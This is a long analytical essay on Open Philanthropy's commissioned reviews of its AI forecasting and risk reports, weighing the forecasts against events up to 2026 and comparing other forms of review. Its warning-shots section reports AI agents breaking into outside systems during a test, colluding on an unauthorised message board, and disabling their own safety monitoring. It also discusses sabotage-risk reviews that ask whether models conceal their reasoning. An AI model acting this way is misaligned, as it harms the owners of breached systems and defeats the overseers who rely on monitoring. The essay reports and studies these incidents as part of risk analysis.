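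Yudkowsky's explanation is weaker. Cotra's report had forecast billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. A participant argued that forecasters trying to please the funder would have been far more bullish. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might secretly have wanted this kind of dissent, but accepted that the forecasters might have been honest and wrong. His theory can explain both agreement and disagreement, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

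Yudkowsky was also sure that his critique of the biological anchors had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. It did get a reply, though, which most of Cotra's reviewers don't seem to have received. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* rejected the comparison with earlier forecasts that had always put AI about 30 years away. It described the model as a tool for informing timelines, a more modest role than the one Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of giving it.

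Nearly everyone in this dispute was defending a past decision, a former employer or an old complaint, and nobody went through the grants one by one. The public list of grants would not resolve the dispute. One participant searched it for the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting project, found nothing, and concluded that Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for it. Steinhardt corrected him. Open Philanthropy had paid the forecasting company directly, so the project was not listed under Steinhardt's name.

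Staff beliefs are only one influence on where the money goes. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, warned that the grants Good Ventures agrees to fund match Open Philanthropy's own cost-effectiveness estimates in some areas but not in others.

### How other writers used the reports

In the examples below, which are not a systematic count, other writers cited the reports far more than the reviews. When they mentioned the reviews, they often did so as a sign of the reports' quality. In 2022, two volunteers who looked for faults in Karnofsky's forecast checked it against the reports and found it consistent with them. They explained that they had not analysed the reviews but that the reviewers seemed credible. A forum user who wanted more urgency about AI supported Karnofsky's estimate by noting that several experts had reviewed the reports and that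 the reports came to similar conclusions. But Cotra's 80% and Davidson's 20% for the same century are not very similar, and some of the reviewers thought explosive growth very unlikely.

Astral Codex Ten called Cotra's report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. Its 2026 retrospective revisits the critiques by Yudkowsky, nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn but does not discuss Roodman or the machine learning researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review the report. Critics who published essays independently had more lasting influence on this debate than those whose comments were posted in a linked folder.

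Some critics kept using the reports they disagreed with. Kokotajlo said in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced each input with one he thought more accurate, and got a median of around 2030. He regarded his later work as building on hers, and thought playing with the model had shifted his intuitions. Yudkowsky asked what use a method was if it could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo agreed that people fit models to their intuitions, and said he used the model to spell out and refine his own.

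In 2022, Lifland ranked the people whose forecasts of AI risk he would defer to. Although his estimate of the risk was six times Carlsmith's, he put people like Cotra and Carlsmith first, ahead of his own forecasting team and superforecasters, because he thought they had good judgement and had spent a great deal of time on the question.

People made some use of the reviews of Carlsmith's report as data. One reader recommended them to the two volunteers as another source of timelines, and Good Judgment pointed its forecasters to Soares's objection.

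### Why the effect is hard to isolate

A review that worked perfectly might leave no trace, because the author would fix the problem before publication. Several of Davidson's reviewers read drafts, and outsiders can't see the effect of private comments or unpublished reviews.

Open Philanthropy also already knew what some reviewers would say, because it had chosen them for their well-developed views. Soares and Kokotajlo, for example, were well-known pessimists. If the staff had already allowed for their opinions, the reviews would have changed little even if the arguments were good. AI was also improving quickly in these years, which gave everybody a separate reason to change their minds.

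Karnofsky also relied on two similar reports that nobody had reviewed, Roodman's projection from long-run economic growth and a study of past AI forecasts. They appear in his summary table beside the reviewed reports, with no sign that he trusted them less. He noted that nobody had reviewed the study of past forecasts only after the two volunteers had asked him to mention any reviews of it or explain why there were none, and he didn't explain why in the note. This suggests that he didn't require a review before relying on a report. The comparison is weak, though, because much of Roodman's analysis also appears in Davidson's growth report, where Jones and the other economists had criticised it.

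## Whose estimates have events since supported?

By December 2026, events had largely settled the dispute over which of Cotra's inputs were wrong and had begun to provide evidence on the other disputes. Carlsmith's premises run to 2070 and Davidson's growth forecast to 2100, so both are still open. Observation alone can't settle Carlsmith's last premise, because whether permanent rule by AI would be a catastrophe is partly an ethical question.

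### Are APS systems nearly here?

The reviewers' credences that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 ran from 10% (Wallace) to more than 99% (Anonymous 2). Today's agents meet a good part of the definition. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for something of that kind (Todd, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Agents also carry out long plans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people, and the length of task that the best models can manage had been doubling about every four months.

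AI models' judgement is weaker. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new tasks included designing tests of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Carlsmith had told Aschenbrenner that he was forecasting something well beyond a human-level language model, so a strict reader could still say that APS systems haven't arrived.

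Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

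This is not an independent check on the reviewers, because Lifland and Kokotajlo are among the authors. Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is hard for outsiders to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence. METR's central estimate was a rough doubling in the speed of progress at Anthropic, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast in which even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up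 as large as the one they now inferred.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who also expects fast progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Even so, an arrival around 2030 would be four decades before Carlsmith's deadline.

### What one outcome can show

If APS systems become feasible before 2070, that outcome would be nine times as likely on Anonymous 1's estimate of 90% as on Wallace's 10%. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then favour Anonymous 1 by nine to one on this question. Wallace's estimate would not be refuted, since events that a careful forecaster puts at 10% should happen about one time in ten.

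The same outcome would barely help decide between Kokotajlo's 77% and Carlsmith's 65%. Arrival by 2030 would be stronger evidence. In their exchange, Kokotajlo gave that a 50% chance and Carlsmith about 20%, so it would favour Kokotajlo's estimate by about 2.5 to 1.

An early date would also be evidence about Davidson's report on priors, which gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Hanson thought 8% might be too high because the true probability might peak later. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the probability did peak, but so soon that 8% was too low.

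Progress so far is weaker evidence about these dates than it looks. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland disagrees with Erdil, who reviewed Davidson's growth report and has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

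Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. For example, most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI. It's a weaker reason to dismiss the Good Judgment panel's 1% risk estimate, because the panel gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, which was higher than Carlsmith's estimate. The panel's risk estimate was low because it expected people to recover from failures, and none of these tests measures whether they would.

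### The biological anchors after six years

In 2026 Astral Codex Ten compared the model with what had happened since, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who took figures from Epoch AI for how fast each input had grown. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, which together amounted to predicting the data centre boom. They made a fairly small omission in ignoring the growing length of training runs. But they had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%.

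| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. A millionfold increase takes almost 11 years at 3.6 times a year and just under six at 10.7 times. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the 2023 version of Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

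Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress than her main source reported, with the computation needed halving about every 30 months instead of every 16. The real rate was a halving every seven and a half months. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have removed only about 30% of the error, again on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the source's choice of an easy test, matching a 2012 image classifier. Later research found that progress looks much slower than at the frontier when measured on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

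Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Roodman's main objection, about how to combine the anchors, therefore concerned a part of the model that had little effect on the median. Multiplying the anchors, as he proposed, would have left less probability on a date as early as 2030, which Cotra had already given less than 10%, so it would probably have made the forecast worse in that respect.

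Events so far have not supported Lin's doubts about scaling, since the relationship between computation and performance has mostly held. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, which has not happened, but he was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra forecast.

Neither Roodman nor Lin made algorithmic progress a main objection. Nostalgebraist mentioned it almost as an aside, in an essay mostly about whether hardware would keep improving. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and also objected that she had used single values for inputs that should have been uncertain. Neither Nostalgebraist nor Hobbhahn was an invited reviewer, and it is unclear from the retrospective whether any of the invited machine learning researchers also raised the point about algorithms.

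Correcting the input moves the date to roughly when many people now expect AGI, but AGI hasn't arrived, so 2030 is still a forecast. Cotra's own forecasts have continued to err in the same direction. In January 2026 she forecast that by December the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March a new model could already do so for tasks of about 12 hours, up from five, and she called her forecast much too conservative (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of about five to 66 hours. Even so, she came third among the 421 people whose predictions for 2025 Epoch AI analysed.

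### Growth is still ordinary

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). That is fast for a rich country but about a seventh of Davidson's 30% threshold, which applies to the whole world and to a full year. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), far below the explosive productivity growth to which Vollrath gave a 20% chance.

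These figures don't favour either side much. Davidson expected explosive growth only after AI could do most jobs. By the figure Todd uses, AI was assisting with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Jones, Vollrath and Davidson would all have predicted ordinary growth in 2026.

Events so far fit Jones's argument about bottlenecks. AI became very good at mathematics and programming. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July, already more than superforecasters had expected for December, but that is still only about a thousandth of world output. Slow adoption would produce the same pattern, though, and it's too early to tell a temporary delay from a lasting limit.

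### Have the warning shots come?

No misaligned system has caused damage anywhere near $1 trillion, so Carlsmith's fourth premise remains untested. But in 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted against their developers' instructions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

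OpenAI responded by pausing some training in August. In late September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one gained limited internet access. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Evidence for Aschenbrenner's side of the argument includes small losses, early warnings and a company that stopped its own work and tightened its controls. Anonymous 1 and Carlsmith had both expected feedback of this kind.

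Soares and Kokotajlo can cite how little the warnings changed. The pauses were short, development continued, and the Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal in June (Information Age (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Soares expected few warning shots, but he meant failures large enough to threaten a trillion dollars of damage, so minor ones don't contradict him. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Cotra on her model, now thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months and has called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz.

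The details of the July episode bear on two narrower disputes. Garfinkel had doubted that a system with flawed objectives would usually seek power. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. To pursue that narrow aim, the agents gained access to other people's computers, which is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense on a tiny scale. One episode can't show how common this is. Aschenbrenner had also thought AI takeover would need either a sudden jump by one system or years of coordinated deception by many. Hundreds of agents did coordinate, but they came from one developer and people discovered what they were doing.

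Wallace's argument that nobody could build APS systems without understanding their motives looks weaker than it did in 2021. Developers have at least built very capable agents without that understanding. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. If developers build APS systems without understanding their motives, Wallace's answers to the other premises imply a risk of about 17%, compared with about 8% on Carlsmith's original numbers.

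### Reviewers who changed their minds

Aschenbrenner's change was the most striking. On Open Philanthropy's form, dated 10 August 2021, he gave APS systems a 25% chance by 2070. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and described controlling systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable technical problem. His low estimate of the risk, 0.5%, had depended partly on people having years of experience with capable AI before APS systems appeared. If APS systems were certain to arrive and his other answers stayed the same, that estimate would rise to about 2%. But those answers also assumed the years of experience, so they would probably have to change.

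Kokotajlo and Lifland now work together at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, though the definition of AGI varied a little in the early years. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

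| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo had made most of the shift in his estimate before he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and he has stayed within about four years of 2030 since. The two reviewers' estimates converged mainly because Lifland changed his. Both pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026 as AI became better at programming. In August 2026 they judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project), and by November they thought AI was speeding up research about five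 months ahead of the scenario.

When Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report, he put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at only 65%, which substantially lowered his estimate of the risk. Changing that answer to 95% and keeping his other five would raise his risk estimate from 30% to 44%.

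## Would another kind of review have told readers more?

Open Philanthropy could have used other kinds of review, and people who study AI risk have since tried several. Each would have fixed some weakness of the commissioned reviews, but none would have shown readers as much disagreement for as little of the critics' time. The most obvious weakness was the choice of critics, which Open Philanthropy could have improved without changing the format.

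### Who the critics were

When Carlsmith posted the first reviews, one reader thought the reviewers were great individually but found the group surprising, particularly for its lack of mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith said he would welcome more reviews from them. The gap is easy to see when he and Garfinkel, neither of them a machine learning researcher, discuss at length whether a network eight layers deep could plan. The reviewers closest to the mainstream were the two anonymous ones, an engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Both put the risk lower than Carlsmith did.

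More AI researchers would have made the panel more representative, but perhaps no more accurate. Open Philanthropy sent Cotra's draft to machine learning researchers, and the model's biggest error, about algorithmic progress, remained. AI researchers as a group have also tended to expect advances later than they came. They might have been more useful on technical questions, such as what training does to a system's goals.

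Many of the other reviewers already knew the arguments, and often the people making them. Garfinkel read drafts of Davidson's first report and reviewed two of the others, so anything he tended to overlook could have been missed in three of the four reports. Some reviewers also had ties to funders. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which stood to gain if Open Philanthropy took the risk more seriously, although he had held his views for years. Aschenbrenner was working for the FTX Future Fund by September 2022, about a year after he filled in his review form.

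The twelve reviewers' estimates differed by occupation, so the panel's median depended partly on who was invited. Soares, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nanda, who worked on AI safety or forecasting, had a median estimate of about 48%. The five academics in philosophy or computer science (Thorstad, Wallace, Tarsney, Levinstein and the anonymous computer scientist) had a median of 2%. If Open Philanthropy had added three reviewers with estimates like the first group's, the panel's median would have risen from 2.75% to 9%. Adding three like the academics would have lowered it to 2%.

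But these connections did not produce agreement. Soares and Aschenbrenner, who had the clearest ties to funders, gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150. A shared background may have subtly influenced which questions seemed worth asking, and having twelve people answer Carlsmith's six questions wouldn't necessarily have revealed that. For the growth report, Open Philanthropy chose reviewers from further outside this circle, and two of the three economists who read the final version rejected its main conclusion.

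The other kinds of review differ mainly in who picks the critics and what the critics can do:

| Kind of review | Who chooses the critics? | Can they block publication? | Do readers see the criticism? | Must the two sides answer each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review | The report's publisher | No | Yes, if the critic agrees | No, though Carlsmith and Davidson did reply |
| Journal refereeing | An editor | The editor can, on their advice | Usually not | The author must answer the referees |
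| Private circulation of drafts | The authors | No | No | No |
| Adversarial collaboration | The organiser | No | Partly, in the organiser's report | Yes |
| Outside review of a company's risk report | Usually the company | No, but some companies have been able to block the review | Yes, apart from redactions | Not formally, but both sides often revise |

### Journal refereeing

At a journal, an editor with no stake in the report would have chosen the critics and could have delayed publication until the author dealt with their objections. The growth report might have gained most from this, because a referee who shared Jones's doubts about bottlenecks could have insisted that Davidson research them before publishing. Instead, readers had to weigh Jones's review against the report themselves.

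The commissioned reviews were at least public, while most journals keep referees' reports private. If an editor had sent Carlsmith's paper to Soares and Thorstad, Soares would have said that its 5% estimate was far too low, and Thorstad that it was more than 200,000 times too high. Whatever the editor decided, readers would probably have seen one number and no sign of the dispute. The editor would also have had to improvise a panel, much as Open Philanthropy did.

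Journals are also slow. The Forecasting Research Institute released its study of an adversarial collaboration in March 2024, and *Risk Analysis* printed the article version, Rosenberg's (2025) *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in its last issue of 2025, though it may have gone online sooner. Timelines can change a lot during such a delay. Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2050 to 2038 in the 18 months after July 2022.

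### Hundreds of private readers

*AI 2027*, the month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, had far more reviewers than any of Open Philanthropy's reports. The authors wrote that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some had read only parts. Someone who helped with the project recalled many dozens of revisions and said the feedback was the most intense he had seen for any big piece of writing.

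Two months after publication, a computational physicist who writes as titotal posted a very long critique of the timelines model that accompanied the scenario. The model forecasts when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It starts from the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, about 15 minutes in early 2025. In one version, which got about 40% of the weight, this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total:

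4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The task length becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. Lifland's threshold for the superhuman coder was a task of ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Without the model's allowance for AI speeding up research, a starting length of 15 minutes reaches that threshold in about 37 months, and a starting length of 15 billionths of a second reaches it in just under 45. Making the starting length 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only about eight months. titotal also found that the model used a fixed 10% rate, with no allowance for uncertainty, although the results depended heavily on it.

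When someone asked whether earlier readers had caught these problems, one of the authors said nobody had raised them. The team had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who got the later drafts of the scenario, but thought almost none of them had looked at it. A few forecasters reviewed it specifically, but the team mostly wanted estimates for its inputs and didn't ask about the model's structure. The author guessed that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

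People then argued about which process was better. The person who had helped with the project thought that months of private technical comments, followed by publicity, were "easily much superior" to titotal's public post. An opponent answered that titotal had also consulted the authors before publishing and had posted the critique on forums, without a publicity campaign. The opponent also suspected that Cotra's biological anchors report had received better feedback than *AI 2027*. Much of the remaining argument was about manners and whether titotal was being fair in calling the forecasts "bad" in a title.

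The author's answer counts against private circulation, at least for the model. Hundreds of people reading whatever interests them can all skip the same appendix. Open Philanthropy's form made skipping harder by asking for a probability and comments on each step. Nobody outside the project can judge how much private comments improved the scenario, and readers may find a mention of hundreds of reviewers reassuring without learning what any of them objected to.

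Private circulation brings in many more people, early enough for the authors to change the text. Criticism after publication can also lead to changes. Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors, agreed to remove an argument that pointed the wrong way, and let the 10% rate vary in a later version, although he still disagreed about the method. titotal also seems to have prompted a correction to a Forecasting Research Institute survey. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say by 2030 that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario, then reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of that scenario.

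Uninvited critics could likewise question the figure for algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, because she had posted the draft and its spreadsheet.

### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, opposing researchers jointly design tests that could settle their dispute, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI risk in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. It recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and people in effective altruism. For eight weeks they read, forecast, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

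The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170, which closes about 7% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Many participants didn't attribute even this small change to the arguments. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

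The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Most of these would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux, so settling the argument between Davidson and Jones would probably have changed few people's minds on Carlsmith's question.

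The exercise located the disagreement more precisely than the commissioned reviews had. Both groups thought that AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100 (the median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Carlsmith's reviewers only had to give probabilities up to 2070, so a reviewer who expected a catastrophe in 2300 would have looked the same as one who expected none.

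The numbers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the institute counted only extinction or an almost total, lasting collapse. A world where AI systems rule over a large and comfortable population could meet Carlsmith's definition but not the institute's. One reader put the chance of extinction at about a fifth of the chance of extremely bad outcomes generally, and thought the focus on extinction might mislead people.

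It's also doubtful that the two sides fully understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but a commenter under its post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point about its own position. That point was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Soares had pressed the same objection on Carlsmith in 2021. Another commenter, by contrast, thought that if an argument can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual doubts about long, complicated predictions.

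For Open Philanthropy, a collaboration of this kind would have required the two sides to answer each other, as Carlsmith and Kokotajlo did voluntarily for a few rounds. A full collaboration would have taken far more time, perhaps 1,200 hours for 22 people if the medians are typical, and would not have solved the selection problem, since the funder's staff again suggested many of the participants. There is still a case for including some familiar people. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, so an objection from Kokotajlo or Garfinkel may have carried more weight with Carlsmith's colleagues than the same objection from a stranger.

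### Outside reviews of company reports

AI companies now publish assessments of their own models' risks and sometimes invite outsiders to review them, a format close to Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky worked on both. He is a main author of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses whether the company's models might sabotage its work and was published with an internal review and one by METR.

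METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an investigation as well as a reading of the report. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, the internal review and sample data. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and then asked for evidence on five matters, including whether training might have taught the model to conceal its reasoning. Anthropic had first described the training pressure to do so as negligible, but after METR's question it looked again, found that this description might be wrong, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one.

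Open Philanthropy could have copied METR's way of recording objections with almost no extra work. For each claim, METR gave separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and its own agreement with the claim. It also marked each objection as minor, significant or critical (serious enough to change the main conclusion). Davidson and nostalgebraist disagreed over how negative the reviews were, and they would have had less to argue about if Davidson's reviewers had used this method.

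METR has also shown one way to deal with reviewers reading superseded drafts. It published two reviews of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, one of the original text and one that anticipated the company's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. In that review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish this. Readers of the growth report have no such record from the four people who reviewed Davidson's drafts.

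The drawback is the company's control over the review. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement in 2025, and Anthropic checked its review before publication but changed nothing. METR said it had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic could still have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither did so nor redacted anything. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were freer, because they were criticising public arguments and could post their comments elsewhere, as Soares did.

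METR got better terms for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

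In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR acknowledges that the companies it has worked with also give it access and computing credits for its research. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline to audit the company.

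Anthropic has slightly loosened its control over the choice of reviewers. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. Open Philanthropy could similarly have let a university department or a journal editor pick half of Carlsmith's reviewers. This would have addressed much of the complaint about insiders while keeping every review public.

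Access to secret evidence would have added little to the commissioned reviews, because Open Philanthropy's reports relied mainly on published research and explicit guesses. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues for keeping evidence about AI risk similarly open. She worries that people are rushing to have outsiders "verify" and "audit" AI companies before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control, and that opaque judgements won't produce those methods. Kokotajlo could put his own inputs into her spreadsheet, but outsiders can't do that with METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.
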